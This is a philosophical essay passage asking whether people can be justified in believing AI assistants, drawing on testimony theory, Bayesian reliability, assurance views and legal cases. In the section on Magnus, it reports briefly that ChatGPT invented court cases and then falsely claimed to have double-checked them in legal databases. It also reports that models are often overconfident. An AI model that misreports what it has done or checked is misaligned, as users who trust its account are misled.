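Critics object that the monitoring doesn't work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber argue from social psychology that people are bad at recognising false statements, so if justification depended on this skill, people would have much less justification than they suppose. This is a serious objection to Fricker's claim that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, since people are poor at telling lies from truths. It is a weaker objection to her starting assumptions, which depend on how often people lie or are mistaken about such things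 rather than on how well listeners can detect it.

Fricker says that her starting assumptions hold only because of contingent facts about people, which hearers know from living among them, and that they would not hold in a community where those facts were different. Monitoring, as she describes it, also requires a small psychological theory of why the speaker said what she did. In a 2023 Oxford talk, *Real and Fake Testimony*, she used the label "fake testimony" for station announcements, Alexa, Siri, the "polite young man" in her satnav and ChatGPT, and asked whether the difference between real and fake testimony also changes how each can spread information. On the principles of her 1994 paper it should, because with an AI assistant there is no mind for the user to interpret and no common knowledge about how such speakers behave. The user therefore needs direct evidence of how often the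 answers are right.

### Children and strangers

Small children are the standard test case used against reductionism. In *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony*, Graham separates three things reductionism requires of a hearer: she must have reasons that don't come from testimony, those reasons must be justified independently of testimony, and she must actually use them. Very young children meet none of these requirements, yet they seem justified in believing their parents. Jennifer Lackey replied that a child too young to have reasons for trusting is also too young to appreciate reasons for doubting, so non-reductionists, who let doubts cancel trust, have the same difficulty. Other reductionists point to experiments in which preschoolers prefer accurate informants. Graham thinks neither reply saves reductionism, and the second is certainly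 weak for children who are only starting to talk.

Fricker suggested in 1994 that people who think her theory is too harsh on small children may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification at all. She later exempted small children. The exemption is reasonable because a child must trust somebody before she can learn the language and ideas she needs to assess anybody. That reason doesn't apply to an adult using an AI assistant, who already knows what a mistake is. It also doesn't clearly apply to a six-year-old who asks a smart speaker how fish breathe, since she can learn to talk without the speaker. A reductionist could say that the adults who put the speaker in her bedroom should do the checking for her.

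The exemption doesn't help with the traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. Gelfert, in *Beyond the 'null setting'*, treats this request as the model of the highly stylised examples that philosophers of testimony have relied on. The example leaves out nearly everything a real traveller would notice. Tim Kenyon replies on the reductionists' behalf that a hearer who knows little about the speaker can still draw on the context. The traveller knows, for instance, that people in a street tend to know the streets nearby, rarely gain anything by misdirecting tourists, and usually say so if they don't know the way. She will also soon find out if the answer is wrong.

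Suppose she now asks an AI assistant for the first time. She knows that a large company sells it and that many people use it, but she doesn't know what it does when it lacks the answer, whereas she has a good idea of what a passer-by does. This may not matter much for directions, because she can still discover the mistake on foot. Fricker says that people are less ready to believe a speaker without checking when a mistake would matter a great deal. So the little she knows about the assistant, though enough when she asks the way to a hotel, may be too little when she asks whether she can take two medicines together.

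### An answer as an instrument reading

If an assistant is not a speaker, a user might treat its answer like a thermometer reading. Philosophers call a belief formed this way instrumental. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues trace the idea to Ernest Sosa's 2006 work in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, and Grindrod's "computational beliefs" are one variety. People trust a thermometer because someone has checked thermometers of that make against known temperatures. No one thinks it deserves trust by default, so the comparison suits a reductionist.

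Unlike an instrument, a speaker has usually come to believe what she says, and a hearer can ask her how. In a 2012 paper on beliefs formed with instruments, Sanford Goldberg argued that this difference affects whose reasoning we should assess. If a pharmacist reasons badly about two drugs, that counts against the customer's belief as well as her own. A clock does no reasoning that can be judged this way, so we can assess only the reasoning of the person who relies on it.

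A good instrument measures one quantity over a stated range, often with a known margin of error, and a technician can test it against a standard. It also has no motive to mislead. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". When a laboratory produces it with a calibrated test, the logs and reference samples can reveal an error. A language model working from text alone may produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in lab reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but only the laboratory's figure depends on how much lead is in the sample.

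An AI assistant doesn't fit neatly with either. Users can question it as they would a person, as Heersmink and colleagues note, but it has no stated range within which it works properly. In March 2023, one of those researchers asked Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google's featured answer was 1503. ChatGPT wrongly answered 1802, with no sign that the question was outside its range.

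Calibrating it would also be difficult. Fricker contrasts testimony with a "barometer" approach, in which someone notes which sounds a group of creatures make in which circumstances, without treating the sounds as speech. She observes that this wouldn't get far with a human language, because so few utterances go regularly with one state of the world. An assistant's answers are just as varied. The woman at home may be the first person to receive those three sentences about those two drugs, in which case there is no record of how often they have been true. People could only record how often the assistant is right about a kind of question, such as whether two common medicines interact.

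### How much a report should change a belief

Probability theory gives an exact account of what such a record is worth. Let r be the probability that a claim p is true before the source says anything. Let a be the chance that the source says p when p is true, and b the chance that it says p when p is false. Once the source has said p, the probability that p is true is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

The top line covers the cases where p is true and the source says p. The bottom line adds the cases where p is false and the source still says p. This is Bayes' theorem applied to reports. Some philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, have used such reasoning to explain how a hearer can gain positive reasons to believe someone.

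Suppose the woman has no idea whether her medicines are safe together, so r = 0.5, and that for questions like hers a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. If the assistant says they are safe, the probability that they are is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Imagine a thousand such questions. In 500 of them the pair is safe, and the assistant says so 450 times. In the other 500 the pair is unsafe, and the assistant wrongly calls it safe 50 times. So 450 of its 500 reassuring answers are right.

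The result depends heavily on r. If only one claim in a hundred of some kind is true, a claim reported by the same source has just over an 8 per cent chance of being true, because in a thousand cases the source gives 9 correct reports and 99 false ones. Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost because he had never met anything like it. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, and the formula supports that judgement, although the accounts were true.

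It also depends more on b than on a. Raising a from 0.9 to 1 raises the woman's 90 per cent only to 91, while cutting b from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it to almost 99. If a and b are equal, the report doesn't change the probability at all, however expert it sounds. A source can therefore make its reports more trustworthy by staying silent when it would otherwise be wrong, even if it sometimes stays silent when it would have been right.

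A person can say something false by mistake or as a lie, so b has two parts. Let m be the chance that the source believes p when p is false, and d the chance that it says p when it knows p is false. If the source always says p when it believes p, then b = m + (1 − m)d. Competence keeps m low and sincerity keeps d low. An honest pharmacist who is mistaken one time in ten and an infallible one who lies one time in ten both have a b of 0.1, so a customer who cares only about whether the answer is true should give their answers equal weight. A pharmacist with both faults has a b of 0.19.

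The split matters because m and d rise in different circumstances. Mistakes become more likely as the subject gets harder, and lies become more likely as the speaker has more to gain. When Joan is selling one of her Japanese prints, she knows as much about it as ever, but d goes up. A listener who understands this can adjust her trust in a situation where she has never heard Joan speak. Fricker prefers this sort of understanding to a bare record of past accuracy. She cites Bertrand Russell's chicken, which was fed every day by the person who eventually killed it, and remarks that it would have done better to interpret its feeder.

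Philosophers dispute whether an AI assistant has beliefs that it could misreport. If it has none, m and d cannot be separated, but testers can still estimate b, and the calculation works as before. However, the user then lacks the same insight the chicken lacked. She may know how often the assistant has been wrong about medicines without being able to tell whether her question is one of the easy ones.

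### Five familiar ways of judging a source

An ordinary user never sees a or b, so she has to estimate them from the signs available to her. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) asks whether any of the usual signs are enough to justify even the modest trust he places in an online shop's website. When the website says that a product is out of stock, he believes it and acts accordingly, though he knows that it could be wrong.

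He sets aside two quick answers. Companies could explain how their models work, but much of that information is secret, and he thinks he could not work out how likely a given output is to be true even from the full details. Someone could publish the percentage of answers that are true, but it would vary with the chatbot, the topic, the wording of the question and the date. He turns instead to five strategies that people use to judge claims they find online. He had earlier applied these strategies to Wikipedia.

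People often accept a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be such an authority because it has no concern for truth. He describes this indifference with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical term "bullshit", meaning speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In his view, a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world that the discourse is about. He suggests that a chatbot trained on chess games, commentary and chatter about chess might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or offer an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. He considers a counterexample in which researchers trained a model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text would also include the history of the game and criticism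 of Shakespeare's play, any of which could distort an answer. He also recalls the two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

A reader may also judge by style. Someone who writes about particle physics the way physicists do has probably spent time learning physics. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this command of a field's language "interactional expertise", and in people it tends to come with some knowledge of the field. Magnus argues that this connection doesn't hold for chatbots, because their training produces the style whether or not the content is right.

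A third sign is plausibility, which can reveal that a claim is false but not that it is true. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science whose name appears in only a handful of papers. ChatGPT credited it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even someone who knows nothing about the subject can see from the thesis's name that two of those are wrong. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, that can be reason enough to believe it if little is at stake. But a chatbot, according to Magnus, doesn't distinguish between asserting and guessing, so its plausible claims don't deserve the same trust.

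The fourth strategy, which he calls calibration, is to test a source on what one already knows and then trust it a little further. This makes sense with a human expert, because it would be a strange coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did. But ChatGPT gave a fairly good account of the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed idea related to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, and then went badly wrong on the thesis itself. When asked about the thesis with no earlier conversation, it had said it had no information. The good answers earlier in the conversation had led it to invent the later ones.

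Finally, people compare several sources and believe what more than one of them reports. Asking the same chatbot again, or several chatbots, adds little. Asking a chatbot along with traditional sources works, but then Magnus sees no reason to include the chatbot.

He doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy, since there may be other methods and people can combine them. Adapting a rule of Collins's, he advises people not to trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. He makes the same demand as a local reductionist, and he also doubts that users can currently meet it.

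### What search, citations and checked proofs change

Magnus's own tests used the ChatGPT of 2023, which answered from its training alone. Reynolds (2026) gives a useful description of what has changed. Facts influenced a text-only model indirectly, because people wrote about them and corrected one another before training began. After training ended, no new fact could reach the model's answers. Search, running code, and cameras each give current facts a route into the answer. Reynolds says a system has corrective control when such a route also allows it to detect and repair new errors. On this argument, each route should help only with tasks that need it. For example, looking things up should help with facts that someone has recorded, while training on people's preferences should improve the manner of an answer before its accuracy. These predictions suggest where to look for improvement but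 do not measure how much there has been.

The case against authority has weakened the most, because Magnus said that proper citation means consulting actual records, and assistants of late 2026 can do that. If the lawyers' assistant had searched a legal database and linked to each opinion, the lawyers could have opened the links, and the authority would have been the court's. Magnus's more general argument was always weaker than it looked, since he trusts the shop's website, which is also indifferent to truth. A source that is indifferent to truth can't be sincere, but its b is high only if nothing else ties its output to the facts.

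Mathematics is the clearest example. Duede and Davey propose that an assistant write its proofs in a formal language so that a simple program can check them. A false theorem then has almost no chance of passing, regardless of the model's goals. The user still has to check that the formal statement matches what she meant to ask.

His point about style still holds. Search makes more of the answers accurate, but a mistaken one is written in the same confident prose, now perhaps with links, which can look like evidence to someone who doesn't open them. A link helps to justify her belief when the page is reliable and supports the claim. It is a further mistake to assume either of these just because there are links.

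On plausible content, he went too far in saying that a chatbot gives no warning when it is speculating, since current assistants often say that they are unsure. But *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports that models frequently confuse established fact, inference, opinion and speculation, and tend to be overconfident. A warning is therefore worth heeding, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that a claim is sound than it would be from a careful person.

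Calibrating trust by checking an assistant's answers is safer than it was for obscure subjects that someone has written about, because an assistant that can search may find the sources, such as the few papers on the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. It is still weak when there is nothing to find or the assistant doesn't search. A user who has checked an assistant on aspirin and penicillin has learned something about its reliability on common drugs, but not much about its reliability on a rare one, and she may not know which of her drugs pharmacologists have written little about. Testers can do better by asking questions from the whole range, including rare drugs, and reporting the results separately for each kind.

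An assistant can now do much of the source comparison for the user. Marchal and colleagues describe research agents, assistants that carry out long searches, cross-check findings across several sources and change their plans when the sources conflict. This answers Magnus's question about why anyone would include the chatbot, because it can read twenty pages while the user reads one. But the pages have to be independent. With the numbers used earlier, two independent reports would raise the woman's confidence from 50 per cent to nearly 99. If the second merely copied the first, it would rise only to 90. Marchal and colleagues add that tests of these systems still mostly check whether claims can be traced to the retrieved pages and whether the citations are correct. An answer drawn faithfully from a bad page would pass such tests.

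So a user in 2026 can often have the kind of reason Magnus asked for, if she can trace the answer back to something she already has grounds to trust. When she can't, most of his doubts still apply.

### Evidence that comes from other people

The woman is unlikely to run a thousand test questions about drug interactions. Any evidence she has about her assistant will mostly be a published score, a newspaper article or a friend's recommendation. These are all testimony, and the reductionist said that her reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The view may therefore seem only to move the problem from the machine to the people who vouch for it.

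Fricker's local version avoids the circle that Coady described. She says that evidence for a speaker's trustworthiness isn't circular as long as it doesn't rely on that speaker's word. People can therefore rely on one another when they assess machines. The woman, for example, can use what testers say about the assistant if she has reasons to trust the testers. Those reasons may come partly from other people, but Fricker never asked anyone to rebuild all her beliefs from nothing.

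A global reductionist who insists that all the reasons must finally be free of testimony cannot reply in this way, because she can count only the user's own checks. People do find out for themselves whether a recipe worked or a train left at the stated time, but such checks are little evidence that an assistant is reliable about pharmacology. Her requirement would leave most users, and the pharmacist's customers, without justification for believing most medical answers.

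The local reply has limits too. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real was relying on the source whose word was in doubt. Someone who asks an assistant how accurate it is does the same, unless the answer leads her to a test that other people ran. A company that publishes scores for its own product is in Joan's position with her prints. The scores may well be right, but a sensible person looks for confirmation from someone with nothing to sell. And if one AI model grades another, and both learned from much the same text, they may share mistakes that the grading doesn't reveal.

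### When the model changes

Even a well-documented record only describes how a chatbot behaved in the past. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because engineers may adjust or retrain a model between conversations. He notes that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or its makers may have patched only that mistake. A user who retries the question cannot tell which. People change as well, but a pharmacist's education doesn't change overnight with no outward sign.

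The reductionist can answer that an old record loses only some of its value. Suppose the woman learns that the company has replaced the model. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the new one is as good on her kind of question, with b still at 0.1, and a 30 per cent chance that b has risen to 0.5. Her estimate of b is now 0.22, and if a has stayed the same, the assistant's reassurance leaves her about 80 per cent confident instead of 90. If earlier replacements had usually improved the answers about medicines, she could reasonably expect a smaller loss. But she needs evidence for that expectation too, and a general reputation for progress is weak evidence about one subject.

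Laboratories have a simpler solution for instruments: they test them again after a repair. Testers could do the same for each new version of a model, but their results help a user only if she knows which version is answering her. Marchal and colleagues propose credentials that would identify the model version behind an AI agent, and public logs of significant updates. These would let a user check whether a test result applies to the version she is using, though they wouldn't show that an answer was right. Without that information, a reductionist should give last year's score little weight.

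## The view that trust needs a speaker who can answer for its words

People rarely have test scores for one another. If asked why she believes that her two medicines are safe together, the pharmacist's customer would probably say that the pharmacist told her. A reductionist considers this answer incomplete without evidence about pharmacists. On the assurance view it can be complete, because a speaker gives a hearer a reason to believe something by vouching for it and taking responsibility for its truth. If people are justified in believing one another in this way, a machine that can't take responsibility for anything can't justify belief in the same way, however good its test scores are.

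### Giving one's word

Suppose the pharmacist leaves a leaflet open on the counter, and the customer reads in it that the two medicines don't interact. Her reason for believing this is the leaflet, even if she guesses that the pharmacist left it there on purpose. When the pharmacist says "yes, you can take them together", the pharmacist also gives the customer her own assurance.

According to the philosopher Edward Hinchman, a speaker tells a hearer something in this sense when she asserts it and the hearer recognises what she is trying to do. She intends to give the hearer a reason to believe it, and she intends the hearer to gain that reason directly by recognising this intention. The customer has a reason to believe the pharmacist because she understands that the pharmacist is inviting her to.

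Hinchman, Richard Moran, Benjamin McMyler and others who hold this view deny that an assurance is evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why using the example of a fingerprint in an ice cream shop. The print is evidence that its owner was there, whether or not he meant to leave it. But a friend's assurance that the shop is open counts in favour of the claim only because she meant it to, and nobody can give an assurance by accident.

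McMyler emphasises that a hearer who is challenged may pass the challenge on to the speaker. If a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe together and a neighbour doubts it, the customer may send him to the pharmacist, who took responsibility for defending the claim when she made it. Someone who reads a thermometer has nobody to send a doubter to, and must defend her reliance on it herself.

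Under Hinchman's definition, the hearer must have a view about what the speaker intends her to recognise about the speaker's own intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children can't think about other minds in this way until they are five or six, and some autistic people learn to much later, if at all. Yet they learn a great deal from what their parents tell them. A defender could loosen the definition so that a child needs only a rough sense that her mother is telling her something and means it. But the more psychological requirements he drops to include children, the harder it becomes to exclude machines on psychological grounds.

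### Trust and reliance

The assurance view fits Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and mere reliance. People can merely rely on a person, as they do on a bridge. Baier mentions Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

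Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, apply this to machines. A patient can blame a doctor who misses a common disease, but a driver has no grounds for resenting a speedometer that fails. They also use Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust. In predictive trust, a person depends on somebody to do something and predicts that he will. In affective trust, she expects her dependence on him to move him to do it. The customer trusts the pharmacist affectively if she expects the pharmacist to take care because a customer is about to swallow the tablets.

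The woman at home can predict that her assistant will be right, but it is less clear that she can expect it to be motivated by her dependence on it. If she writes that she is about to take both tablets, its answer may become more cautious, so it responds to her situation in some way. But for Baier, trust concerns another's good will, and a cautious answer is weak evidence that the assistant has any.

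Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that testimony makes sense only among people, who are subject to social norms and lose standing when they break them. They reject the label "quasi-testimony", which some philosophers use for machine statements that resemble testimony but that nobody can punish the machine for. Their opening example is awkward for anyone who thinks that belief requires an accountable source. Seventeen doctors saw a boy with chronic pain, and he got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. The case shows that a source nobody can blame may be right where accountable people have failed, although it doesn't show how often such answers are right.

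### The testimony gap

When a self-learning machine causes harm that no person could foresee or control, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a similar gap arises when people believe what machines produce.

This view starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion as an action for which others can hold the speaker responsible. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper commits herself to the claims that it conducts electricity and isn't aluminium, and she owes reasons to anyone who questions her. She also commits herself to acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to flee doesn't grasp what the sentence means.

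Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't be responsible, partly because nobody could tell whether a machine felt remorse or whether punishing it had worked. They add that their argument would work equally well with any other explanation of why machines aren't responsible. If asserting requires responsibility, machines can't assert anything. On their view, a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for them.

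That last claim is too strong, as one of their own examples shows. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. He grants that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a photocell. But she can't take over a claim from the parrot and reason from it, as she could with a person, because the parrot hasn't made one. A reliable squawk is still evidence, though. Sparrow and Flenady themselves allow that someone may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something, and form beliefs on that basis, so long as she accepts responsibility for doing so. A reductionist would ask much the same of the woman at home.

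Unlike the parrot, an assistant can work out what follows from its sentences. Sparrow and Flenady reply that ChatGPT might report that red things are coloured, but couldn't stop at a red light or answer for failing to stop. Assistants that operate software and other equipment can now act on some of what they say. This weakens the first part of the reply, but not the part about answering for a failure.

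The more useful part of their argument is about who may vouch for a machine. That person needs suitable qualifications, some way of telling whether the machine works properly, and a record of sound judgment that her peers recognise. She doesn't need a complete explanation of how it works. For example, a hospital pharmacist might test an assistant for months and then tell her colleagues they may use it to check common drug interactions. They would then be relying on her. If an answer turned out to be wrong, "the machine said so" might help to excuse her, but it wouldn't justify what she had told them. Sparrow and Flenady think people rarely notice that a machine needs someone to vouch for it, because someone usually already has. It is much harder to say who has vouched for the answer on the woman's screen at home.

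### Whether an assistant can assert anything

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something must meet two requirements to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that their purpose is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because the purpose of its outputs is to be likely continuations. Further training for correctness, or for agreement with reliable sources, may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think this training doesn't produce a speaker whom anyone can sanction.

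Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that on this account a speaker can be sanctioned only if people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users and testers keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human feedback arguably makes a model sensitive to their judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which losing credibility is bad for a current chatbot. They think a chatbot would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, for the loss to be bad for it.

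They support this with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds, but it still seems wrong to say that they have sanctioned it or that it asserts anything. This is a good reason to deny that the thermometer is a speaker, but not to distrust it, since the button makes it more accurate.

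Williams and Bayne take seriously the idea that chatbots do assert. People use chatbots largely because their outputs are informative often enough. Users also accept a false sentence in a story they asked for but call the same sentence a hallucination when it answers a question, which makes sense only if the chatbot presented it as a fact. Chatbots will also usually explain an answer, defend it when challenged, and take it back when someone shows it to be wrong.

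But they list several conditions for assertion that chatbots may fail to meet. Ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand assert nothing, because they neither understand the sentence nor intend to say anything. Many accounts also require a speaker to be capable of belief, to keep track of what her audience knows, and to stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

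Williams and Bayne think that most of these abilities come in degrees, as they do in small children. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!" She only partly understands what she is saying, knows little about other minds, and has no reputation to lose. Williams and Bayne call this stage on the way to assertion "proto-assertion". They think chatbots are proto-assertors too, but with a different mix of abilities, including a firmer grasp of many words.

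This is a sensible description, but it doesn't give the woman at home what the pharmacist gives her customer on the assurance view. A father who hears "zoo!" usually works out where his daughter has been from what she says and what he knows about the nursery's plans, rather than taking her word for it. A listener likewise has to interpret a proto-assertion and supply much of the justification for believing it herself.

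Other philosophers think chatbots lack an ability that speech acts require. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that speech acts require understanding other minds, which means understanding what causes people to think and act. It adds that language models can't do this because they can't learn or understand causal relations. The claim about causal relations is doubtful, because the texts that models learn from describe many experiments and their results, and assistants that can run code can carry out some experiments themselves.

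*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* argues instead that models don't show their listeners respect. A cooperative speaker respects her listener by considering what he is trying to find out and trying to get it right for him. In a shared undertaking, a listener who benefits from this respect ought to return it, or he takes advantage of the speaker. People don't owe language models this respect, so models can't have been showing it to them. The conclusion is only as secure as the premise that people owe models no such respect.

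The paper also discusses an objection based on an airport loudspeaker. A computer may now read out the announcement that an employee used to read, and passengers seem to learn from it in the same way. The paper replies that if respect plays no part, the machine passes on information in a fundamentally different way from a person giving her word. That may be correct, but passengers still learn from the machine which gate to go to.

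### Answers as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers a way to accept that assistants can't assert anything without concluding that the people who talk to them are confused. Many theories of language imply that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because no one produced it with the intention of communicating. Mallory accepts this but thinks that users treat the output as meaningful within a game of make-believe, as children might treat the floor as lava. He applies this even to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the early chatbot ELIZA and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. On this account, she could play along without believing that the program understood her.

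People can learn facts by pretending. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can learn where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou, even if Siri says so only within a pretense.

Williams and Bayne object that the account leaves too little difference between a chatbot and a calculator, since it treats the calculator as merely a poorer prop for a conversation. The account also faces a problem about justification. Imagining Italy as a boot teaches people where Crotone is because Italy has roughly that shape. Pretending that a chatbot is an expert on medicines teaches people about medicines only if its outputs match the facts. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments and leaves it to others to say how much credence each deserves. Make-believe can therefore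 explain how the woman makes sense of her assistant's answer, but to be justified in taking the tablets she also needs some reason to think the answer is accurate.

### Whether the company speaks through the machine

A more practical proposal is that the assistant speaks for somebody who can answer for its words. Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compared the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is her father's. If the company that makes the assistant is in the father's position, the woman at home has the company's word that her medicines are safe to take together.

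People can assert things through others. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* describes how Barack Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, said in 2017 that Obama had not ordered surveillance of any American citizen. Lewis spoke, but Obama made the denial. This works only if the person represented has authorised the spokesperson, and the audience knows about the arrangement and understands it. The spokesperson may have some freedom to choose the words. It matters whose assertion it is because an assertion entitles the audience to rely on it and to hold whoever made it to account.

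Some machines can meet these conditions. The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel imagine a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind every fine. A driver who receives one knows that the department is fining him. But a company that offers a general assistant usually hasn't committed to standing behind every answer about medicines, history and cooking. Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, it isn't clear which person or company, if any, is making the assertion.

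They add an argument from Butlin and Viebahn that applies even when there is a candidate. Some proxies only read out a script, but current assistants do much more than that. Other proxies use their own judgment to represent someone's views. Such a proxy makes her own assertions about what those views are, and can deserve criticism if she gets them wrong. So an assistant can be this second kind of proxy only if it has the abilities that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

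Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that the duties created by speech are owed to particular people. If a friend says that the bank is open on Sundays and it isn't, she owes an explanation to the person she told. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that goes on learning after someone buys it. If its owner uses it to order chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes him an apology, because he was dealing with Amazon. If it tells him that the sun is shining and he gets wet, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, which couldn't control or predict that sentence. The same applies if Alexa was supposed to switch on the oven at six and didn't, and the company's technicians can find no fault. In these last two cases, no one can answer to the owner for what Alexa said.

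Löhr concludes that we must either broaden the idea of responsibility so that some chatbots can have it, or accept that they don't really speak, and finds the first option more attractive. But it is hard to see what users would gain from it. Assistants already apologise when someone corrects them, and calling the apology an exercise of responsibility wouldn't improve later answers or compensate anyone for the mistake.

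Löhr's examples also make the company's excuse look better than it often is. A shop can't predict everything a new employee will say to customers, but it chose to put him behind the counter and usually has to deal with the consequences. The same reasoning applies to a business that puts a chatbot on its website.

### Disclaimers and rulings

A Canadian tribunal reached that conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow refunds for completed travel. The airline refused his application and later argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot.

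The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning shows how a company can be liable for a sentence that none of its employees wrote or approved.

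Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal also had to decide whether he had reasonably relied on the chatbot. It found that he had, because he had no reason to think one part of the website was less accurate than another. This question was separate from whether the airline was responsible for its website. If he had known the chatbot was wrong, the airline's responsibility wouldn't have made it reasonable for him to believe it.

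OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, won a different sort of case in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI, giving weight to the company's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and to the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the statement. The ruling offers little guidance on what a company owes a user who does believe a false answer and is harmed as a result.

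An airline's chatbot that explains the airline's own fares is close to being a spokesperson, because the airline put it there for that purpose and customers know it. A general assistant that summarises a lawsuit or answers a question about medicines is speaking about matters on which its maker has given nobody its word. In its 2025 terms of use, OpenAI told users not to treat the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. The law in many countries limits how far such terms can protect a business from liability to consumers, but OpenAI's terms are still hard to read as authorising the assistant to give the company's word about medicines.

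Suppose the pharmacist said, "Yes, you can take them together, but don't take my word for it." She would have withdrawn her assurance, and on the assurance view the customer would have lost the reason it gave her to believe the answer. A general warning under every answer from an assistant has the same effect. The warning matters much less to someone who treats answers as evidence. It appears under right and wrong answers alike, so she can't use it to decide which ones to doubt, and if she already knew how often the assistant was wrong, she learns nothing new from it.

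### The eavesdropper

Jennifer Lackey's objection to the assurance view concerns someone who overhears an assurance meant for another person. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn secretly listens. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend, are equally good at judging what people say, and have no reason for doubt. Your friend has assured only you, yet your belief seems no better justified than Evelyn's. If so, the assurance seems to contribute nothing to your justification.

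The same thing can happen at the pharmacy. A man in the queue takes the same two medicines as the customer and overhears the pharmacist tell her that they don't interact. If the answer didn't depend on her own health, he has as much reason as she does to believe it.

A defender can reply that the two have different reasons, even if their beliefs are equally well supported. The man's reason is a piece of evidence, that a pharmacist said this to somebody, while the customer's reason is that the pharmacist told her. If the neighbour challenges her, she can pass the challenge to the pharmacist, who owes her an answer. The man can repeat what he heard, but he can't complain that the pharmacist misled him, because the pharmacist wasn't speaking to him. Löhr's point about duties owed to particular people helps to explain this real difference. But the difference is in what each of them can demand,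 and Lackey's question was how well justified their beliefs are.

A stronger reply draws on Faulkner's affective trust. The pharmacist checks both boxes carefully because she knows that a customer is depending on her, and her sense of responsibility makes her answer more likely to be true. On this reply, assurance does contribute to justification, and the man who overhears her in the queue is as justified as the customer because he benefits from the same care. But this weakens the assurance view, because responsibility now supports belief by making speakers more reliable, and engineering might do the same for a machine.

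### A complaint or a reason to believe

The assistant addresses its answer to the woman at home, but if nobody is answerable for it, she has no more claim on a speaker than the man in the queue does. If the answer is wrong, she may be able to sue a company, though its disclaimers may weaken her case, but she can't ask someone who gave her his word to account for it.

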